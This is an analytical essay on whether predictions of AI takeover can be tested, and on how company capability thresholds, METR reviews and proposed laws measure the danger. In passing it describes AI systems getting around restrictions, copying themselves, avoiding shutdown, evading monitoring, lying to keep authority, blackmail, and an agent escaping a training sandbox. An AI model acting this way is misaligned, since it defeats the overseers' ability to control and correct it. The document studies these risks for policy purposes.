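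Rewording can fix a claim that is untestable in principle, for instance by replacing "able to take over" with a list of tasks. It doesn't help with the silent attack, because researchers would have to find a consequence of the claim that appears before the attack, and there may not be one.

If an AI would give no warning before attacking, the prediction that it will attack can't be tested in advance. This doesn't make an attack less likely, just as an asteroid hidden by the sun's glare is no less dangerous because astronomers can't see it. But it does affect how confident anyone should be. Astronomers could be sure of an impact they hadn't seen coming only if a well-tested theory, such as gravity, implied it, and nobody has a theory of AI minds that is as well tested. Putting the chance of a silent attack at 5% admits this uncertainty and may be enough to justify expensive precautions, but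 anyone who puts it at 99% needs to explain where the confidence comes from.

### Whether the danger could be invisible to science

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider whether a real risk of extinction could be impossible to study scientifically. They examine "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. The original Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

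The argument for an AI catastrophe has four steps. People will specify an AI's goals imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define precisely. An AI with a badly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, since almost anything in it could be a resource. Enough disruption would kill everyone. Restrictions on the AI will fail if it is powerful enough.

Nobody should test this hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect experiments usually require powerful AI, which increases any existing risk. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask what a theoretical model would need in order to help evaluate the hypothesis.

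They explain their method with a rocket. Alice is sure that hers will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because she has pointed it at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't tell them whether Bob is right, however precisely it describes the rocket. A cruder model with a moving Moon might. A model therefore has to contain whatever the argument depends on. For the argument about extinction, this gives five conditions:

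1. *Someone has tried to make the model accurate.* The abstract game of chess is a good model of a recreational chess match, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.
2. *Human values aren't simple labels.* If the AI chooses between one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the modeller has assumed away the problem of specifying a goal.
3. *The AI can change or dismantle almost anything.* Software for virtual conferences fails this condition, because most of the objects in its rooms are inert.
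4. *Humanity can go extinct.* A boat-racing game in which the player can crash the boat is not enough.
5. *The AI has a way around its restrictions.* It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its world, or use some effect that its designers didn't foresee.

Each condition makes a model more complicated. To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to find a strategy for each goal and show rigorously that it was nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker. A perfect simulation of Earth would satisfy all five conditions, but nobody could solve it. Extinction by AI might therefore be too complicated to analyze in theory and too dangerous to test by experiment, which would make it "invisible to existing scientific methods".

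Kovarik and colleagues say only that this might be true. They also mention that researchers may be able to avoid the problem by splitting the question into parts and studying each with a manageable model. Bob, for example, could measure how fast the Moon moves without launching a rocket. Researchers could use one model to study how badly people specify goals and another to study how AIs get around restrictions, though someone would still have to judge what the combined results imply.

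Kovarik and colleagues' requirement of proof is also stricter than most sciences can meet. Climate scientists, for example, rely on simulations that nobody can solve exactly. Kovarik and colleagues themselves accept that a model that meets the five conditions could be a useful testbed even if it allowed no proofs. Their worry that experiments require dangerous AI now matters somewhat less, because companies are building more powerful AI anyway and studying it adds little to the danger.

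The phrase "pursued to the extreme" is a bigger problem for using the hypothesis in a threat model. If an AI pursued its goal hard and killed nobody, a defender of the hypothesis could say that it hadn't gone far enough. Kovarik and colleagues left the phrase vague on purpose, and they distinguish their version from a quantitative one that would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause harm. We would need the quantitative version to judge whether to worry about a particular AI.

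### Asking the two sides what they expect

The obvious way to find out whether pessimists and optimists expect different things before a catastrophe is to bring them together and ask. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were experts in a relevant field who were "concerned" about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them. The eleven "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

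The two groups' forecasts barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

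| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. Finding no such capabilities would reassure the concerned group, because AI would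 have improved for years without developing them. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A good question can still leave a sceptic's estimate low, because a forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't, and $0.2 \times 3.37 + 0.8 \times 0.41$ is about 1. This is an informative question by the study's standards, but a sceptic who saw the event happen would more than triple their estimate and still be far below 20%.

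The table suggests another reason. Someone who expects AI to displace humans in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2450 both expect people to be in charge in 2030. The two groups disagree much less about the next thousand years than about this century. Much of their dispute is therefore about how fast AI will displace humans, and seven years was a short time in which to observe that.

The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that seek power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities weren't strong cruxes for either group. One highly informative question was whether participants' own peers would change their minds, perhaps because that would mean something surprising had happened.

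These were only 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts in general. The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people survived or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AIs ruled over comfortable humans wouldn't count, and no forecaster will be able to confirm that a collapse has lasted a million years.

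Disagreements like this can persist in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% of responses described some change of belief, 24% described none, and another 41% described it as complicated. Specialists and superforecasters had also failed to agree about AI in an earlier tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's views much.

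### What the first results showed

That tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

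The experts weren't more accurate than the superforecasters overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for instance, and the experts more so. The researchers also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe. So we have learned something from the results so far about the speed of AI progress, but very little about whose forecasts of extinction to trust, and the superforecasters' low estimates haven't been shown to be wrong. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

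The institute now also regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one wave, in which the institute asked how AI might set off an explosion in its own capabilities. Such questions test a step in a threat model rather than its conclusion.

Some of the panel's forecasts could be checked very quickly. In the April and May 2026 wave of the survey, panellists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos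 at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The next wave was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who expects ordinary industrial accidents can both predict such an event, so its occurrence would not show which of them is right. The details might be more informative. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and a blackout that an AI caused by mistake would be weaker evidence about takeover than one it caused to avoid a shutdown.

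The panel also gave forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2%. If progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that progress in capabilities wasn't a strong crux, but the 2023 participants were different people, and they were considering more modest milestones and a much more extreme catastrophe. Very rapid progress would apparently change experts' minds a good deal, though the median expert would still think such a catastrophe unlikely.

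### Forecasts that could fail soon

The AI Futures Project has attached more specific dates to its view than most. In February 2026 it graded its *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025, and it has revised its forecasts several times since. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

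In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a weakness in how they had been predicting when an automated coder will arrive. They had relied on METR's measurements of task length, but it is unclear how long a task an automated coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. So they added two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives programmers and AI companies' revenue. Such a change is reasonable if forecasters announce it before the results arrive. If they made it afterwards, they would be doing what Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

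In November 2026, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up its own development about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, even though the panel's definition requires only that AI outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. The panel answered about six months before METR's findings, so some of the experts may have changed their minds. Most of the panel's forecasts will have been far too late if AI clearly beats top experts by the end of 2027, and the AI Futures Project will have been badly wrong if human experts are still well ahead in 2035.

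Either result would mostly be evidence about how soon someone builds very capable AI, and only indirectly about whether that AI will attack anyone. People could learn that Kokotajlo was right about the date and still not know who was right about takeover.

Some forecasts now put a date on the danger. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, critics will probably call this a failed prediction. Whether they are right will depend on the probability attached to "potentially". A year without a takeover would be strong evidence against a forecast of 90%, but only weak evidence against a forecast of 5%.

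### Results that would separate the rivals

Pessimists and optimists both expect AI to become much more capable, to cause some serious accidents, and to be polite to most of its users. They disagree about whether people get what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict from its training. Barnett and colleagues think training shapes an AI about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person. For example, someone raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

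They also disagree about why. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They expect this finer control to make the results more predictable.

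Researchers can use existing models to test whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations. For example, they could train a model to be honest, then give it new tools and more authority than it had in training. A pessimist and an optimist would publish their predictions before seeing the results. Suppose the pessimist gives a 40% chance that the model will lie to keep its authority, and the optimist gives 5%. If the model lies, the odds shift towards the pessimist by a factor of eight. If it is honest, they shift towards the optimist by a factor of about 1.6, because the optimist gave honesty a 95% chance and the pessimist gave it 60%. If the tests were independent, it would take five honest results to outweigh one lie.

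The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the occasional case of blackmail can matter more than thousands of polite conversations, and why a long enough run of good behaviour should make a pessimist less pessimistic. Researchers would need to repeat the tests with each generation of models. If both sides kept predicting behaviour equally well, they would have learned that their theories make the same predictions about AI that people can still control. If the optimists' predictions got worse as the models became more capable, that would be a warning, possibly years before any AI could take over.

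## Thresholds in company policies and proposed laws

AI companies and governments have to act before anyone knows whose predictions are right. Many of them use thresholds, which require a developer to add safeguards, delay the release or stop when its model reaches a stated level.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year, with each possible disaster weighted by its probability. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as finding a serious flaw in a widely used program without help.

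Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose $n$ people a year attempt a biological attack. Each has a probability $p_0$ of succeeding without AI and $p_1$ with it, and a successful attack kills $D$ people. Then

$$\text{extra expected deaths a year} = n \times (p_1 - p_0) \times D.$$

A risk threshold limits the expected deaths a model adds, which are the number of attempts times the increase in each attempt's chance of success, $p_1 - p_0$, times the deaths per success. A capability threshold limits only that increase, or a proxy for it. If there are 10 attempts a year and a success kills 100,000 people, a regulator who allowed at most 1,000 extra expected deaths a year would have to stop any model that raised the chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points.

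Nobody can find out $n$ or $D$ by testing a model, and Koessler and colleagues note that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. They suggest that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies still have to guess how many attackers there are, but they can do so when they write the policy instead of before every release. The guess becomes part of the linking claim, which was listed separately in the five-claim rewriting of "AI able to disempower humanity".

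Risk can also change while capability stays the same. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The models were no more capable than before, but Anthropic had overestimated its safeguards against misuse.

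### Harm and ability in one sentence

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three company policies with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on deployment: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Despite the name, many of these thresholds mention a harm as well as a capability. Here is one from each company's 2025 policy, in paraphrase:

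| Company | Threshold | Words for a testable ability | Words for a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons of mass destruction | "help", "basic technical backgrounds" | "deploy", "weapons" |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | "novices", "compared with the tools of 2021" | "threats" |
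| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources an advantage in reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale | "advantage in reference scenarios" | "expected harm at severe scale" |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

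OpenAI's threshold comes closest to describing an experiment, because it specifies who gets the help and what to compare it with. Google DeepMind's threshold begins with a capability but ends with a level of risk. Two evaluators could therefore agree on how much the model helps in every reference scenario and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold, because one expects ten attackers a year and the other expects none.

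None of these companies can test the harm itself, so evaluators have to measure a safe substitute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to do this for biological weapons. Evaluators ask novices, some with access to a model and some without, to simulate a core sequence of steps, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). AI models already did better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But such tests don't measure hands-on skill or show whether a beginner would ask the right questions or be able to use the answers.

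The 153 participants worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half, chosen at random, had access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet. The researchers registered the design in advance and fixed their statistical plan before they knew which results came from which group. Independent judges decided who had succeeded.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. With the tasks pooled, the best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

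This is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It also shows why companies shouldn't treat a model's high score on a written test as proof that it has crossed a threshold defined by how much it helps people.

The result is much weaker evidence that the models added no danger. With so few successes, a rough calculation puts the effect of AI on the completion rate for the core tasks between a fall of nine percentage points and a rise of six. The regulator in the invented example needed to know about a rise of 0.1 points. A trial would need nearly two million novices to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Experiments of a realistic size can rule out a large increase in ability, but when the harm is a rare disaster, a very small increase may matter.

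The trial also tested novices using models from one summer. People with some training might benefit more from AI because they would know which answers to distrust. The trial's models were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026.

If half of the AI group had finished, the trial would have shown that AI helps novices with these tasks. It wouldn't have measured how many people want to carry out an attack, how many would get through the steps that the trial left out, or how often the police or a supplier would stop them. A company would still need a linking claim to turn that result into a number of deaths. But the trial would have supplied one term that people had been guessing, which is probably as much as we should expect of it.

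### When the claim is that models are too weak

People also use capability thresholds to reassure. They argue that a catastrophe would require an ability the model lacks, so the model can't cause one.

The claim that a model can't cause a disaster because it lacks certain abilities also depends on a linking claim that every route to disaster, including routes nobody has thought of, requires an ability the model lacks. A warning requires only one route that would work, so the reassuring claim can be harder to support, even when it is true.

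Anthropic's August report gives separate claims to support its view that the risk from misalignment is low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without people noticing. Another, which the report states explicitly, is "Threat modeling is sufficient". If Anthropic has overlooked a route to disaster, a model could pass all of Anthropic's tests and still be dangerous.

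METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

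A company whose models are safe only because they are weak will lose that protection as they improve, so it has to know when they are no longer weak. The tests for this are getting worse. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR evaluators reached a similar conclusion about public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

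Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it redacted nothing. Material that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low as of July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. However, they show that a company and its reviewer can disagree about a capability threshold even when they have much of the same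 data.

People outside a company are in a worse position to judge whether it has reached a threshold, and they may be unable to check even when the company can measure it perfectly well. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

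Reviewers can also reject the argument for a threshold decision without claiming that the decision was dangerous. METR's original review of Anthropic's February report found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic could answer that objection with better evidence about the same models.

### Definitions that a court could apply

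A company can interpret its own vague policy as it goes along, but a law has to state in advance what people may not do. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. A ban on "AI that could disempower humanity" would be very hard to apply under this standard. The prosecutor would have to prove that the system would have caused a disaster that hadn't happened, and the developer would have had to know this before building the AI.

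The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly avoids circular definitions. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention harm, so an official can apply it by comparing models. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, the Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Unless the developer can show that its model is an exception, it must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

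The Act therefore settles the linking claim by law. Legislators have decided that models this capable deserve extra scrutiny, so an official doesn't have to prove that a particular model would hurt anyone. The legislators could be wrong, but a company can still find out whether the rule applies to it.

Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones, the best model would have high-impact capabilities even if every leading model were harmless. A slightly weaker model might fall outside the definition even if it, like the leading models, could kill millions of people. A model can also lose its high-impact status without changing, when someone releases a better one.

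The fixed number of operations doesn't have this problem, but it becomes outdated as developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so most of those models would have fallen below it.

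### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further than requiring scrutiny. According to their summary, people who violate its prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

An AI counts as superintelligent under either of two definitions. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI with "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or "undermining" the American government.

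The first definition, which is about capabilities, is too broad because it doesn't specify which humans the AI has to match or how many tasks make a broad range. If the standard is an average adult and a few dozen kinds of office work are enough, many existing models qualify. *Reason* magazine made this criticism in November 2026, writing in a headline that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". Greenblatt's definition of top-human-expert-dominating AI suggests how much detail would be needed to exclude existing models.

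According to *Reason*, the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Listing precursors is sensible because officials can look for them before the danger arrives. But it makes the criticism about present systems harder to answer, because today's AI may already have traits that appear well before superintelligence. The sponsors' summary separately mentions subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would monitor and remove. By September, an OpenAI agent had already escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

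Covering existing AI may suit the sponsors, who also want to pause advanced AI development until a regulator has clear rules. A pause has to cover companies' current work to have any effect. Covering existing AI is a bigger problem for the permanent ban, because the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. On a broad reading, that would include products people now use for ordinary work.

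The second definition is circular in the way that matters for a law, because "sufficient" presupposes the linking claim, as "enough" does in the playbook's definition of a state of vulnerability. The definition also specifies no probability, so a prosecutor could call an AI with a 5% chance of disempowering humanity sufficiently capable, while the developer's lawyer could argue that an AI that would probably fail is not. And "undermining" a government might include an effective disinformation campaign, which falls far short of disempowering humanity.

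An AI has to meet only one of the definitions, and most systems that could plan and carry out a takeover would already match people across a broad range of tasks, so the circular definition will often make no difference. It matters for an AI that is weak at almost everything but brilliant at persuasion, as in Kokotajlo's third scenario, and a court would have the least to guide it in such a case.

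Another American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, uses a narrower definition for a milder purpose. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that does at least as well as people in *most* domains, can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, and could potentially change itself to get around human control. The government would use this definition to decide what to assess. Including an AI by mistake would lead to an unnecessary evaluation, so vagueness would do less harm than in a law that sends people to prison.

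Sanders and Casar could keep the harm in their definition as a statement of purpose and use tests to decide which systems the law covers. Their agency could publish a list of capabilities, say how it will measure them, and revise the list as AI and its surroundings change. A developer could then be guilty of building a system with a listed capability, but not of failing to foresee a catastrophe.

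### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that is defined without reference to any harm or task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

To calculate it, researchers give a model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. For a text of $N$ pieces,

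$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better predictions lower the perplexity. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage where a model learns from a huge amount of text.

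overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, and the next window is around 2.0.

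These small differences in perplexity apparently separate a chatbot from an AI that does original mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which score. This makes it very hard to set a limit, because a regulator could measure perplexity to two decimal places without knowing whether 0.70 or 0.60 was the dangerous level.

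OpenAI's leaders haven't chosen a number either. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limit would then be expressed as a perplexity score, but the choice of score would depend on people's ability to oversee AI, which is much harder to measure than perplexity.

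Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The most basic problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compares OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, and 凤凰网 reports the scores. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o's loss is also roughly the same as o3's, and that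 much of the 22-point gain between them came from reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Even when every company is honest, losses are hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, they depend on the training data and on how each model splits text into pieces.

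The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would still be possible under a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models, with a range from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would slow AI progress by about half at most. Ivanov calls this assumption far from certain, and the estimate might be optimistic, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

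A slowdown of that size could still be worthwhile, because it would give people more time to correct mistakes before AI reaches a given level. But this would be an argument for limiting how fast AI advances, and it gives no reason to think that a model below the cap is safe.

Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so some of these objections apply only to a rule that uses perplexity alone. Kaplan would add three things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people fear, but each is harder to measure. A model may hide its ability to evade monitoring, and METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the effect on research.

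### Easy to measure, far from the harm

In both company policies and laws, the thresholds that can be measured most clearly often require the most guesswork about how the measurements relate to the harm.

| Measure | What an observer needs | What can go wrong between the measure and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The company's records | Better methods produce a more capable model from less computation |
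| Perplexity | The pretrained model and some unseen text | Reinforcement learning adds abilities that the score leaves out |
| Benchmark score | The finished model and a set of tasks | The model may do well on tests without helping anyone do the real task |
| Trial with people | Volunteers, laboratories and months of work | The harm requires further steps, and newer models arrive before the results |
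| Expected harm | Forecasts of attackers, defences and deaths | Nothing is left out, but nobody can check the forecasts in time |

A rule can be useful even if it measures something only indirectly connected to the harm. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They require a definition of "capabilities activities" that companies can't evade by relabelling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way even if they disagreed about which work improves AI.

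The simplest definition that meets these requirements counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield would make exceptions, partly so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on safety, but when in doubt they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. None of this requires knowing how capable an AI must be to take over the world, although the case for slowing down still rests on the belief that some future AI might.

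The question is harder to avoid for a threshold meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones. One option is to use a simple measure to decide when a more demanding one is necessary. The EU does something like this when it treats a large amount of training computation as a reason for further assessment. A perplexity limit could work the same way, with each new low triggering tests of the finished model against realistic defences. The simple measure would have to catch every model worth testing. Perplexity alone would have flagged GPT-4.5 but missed o3, so a large reinforcement learning run would need to trigger the tests too.
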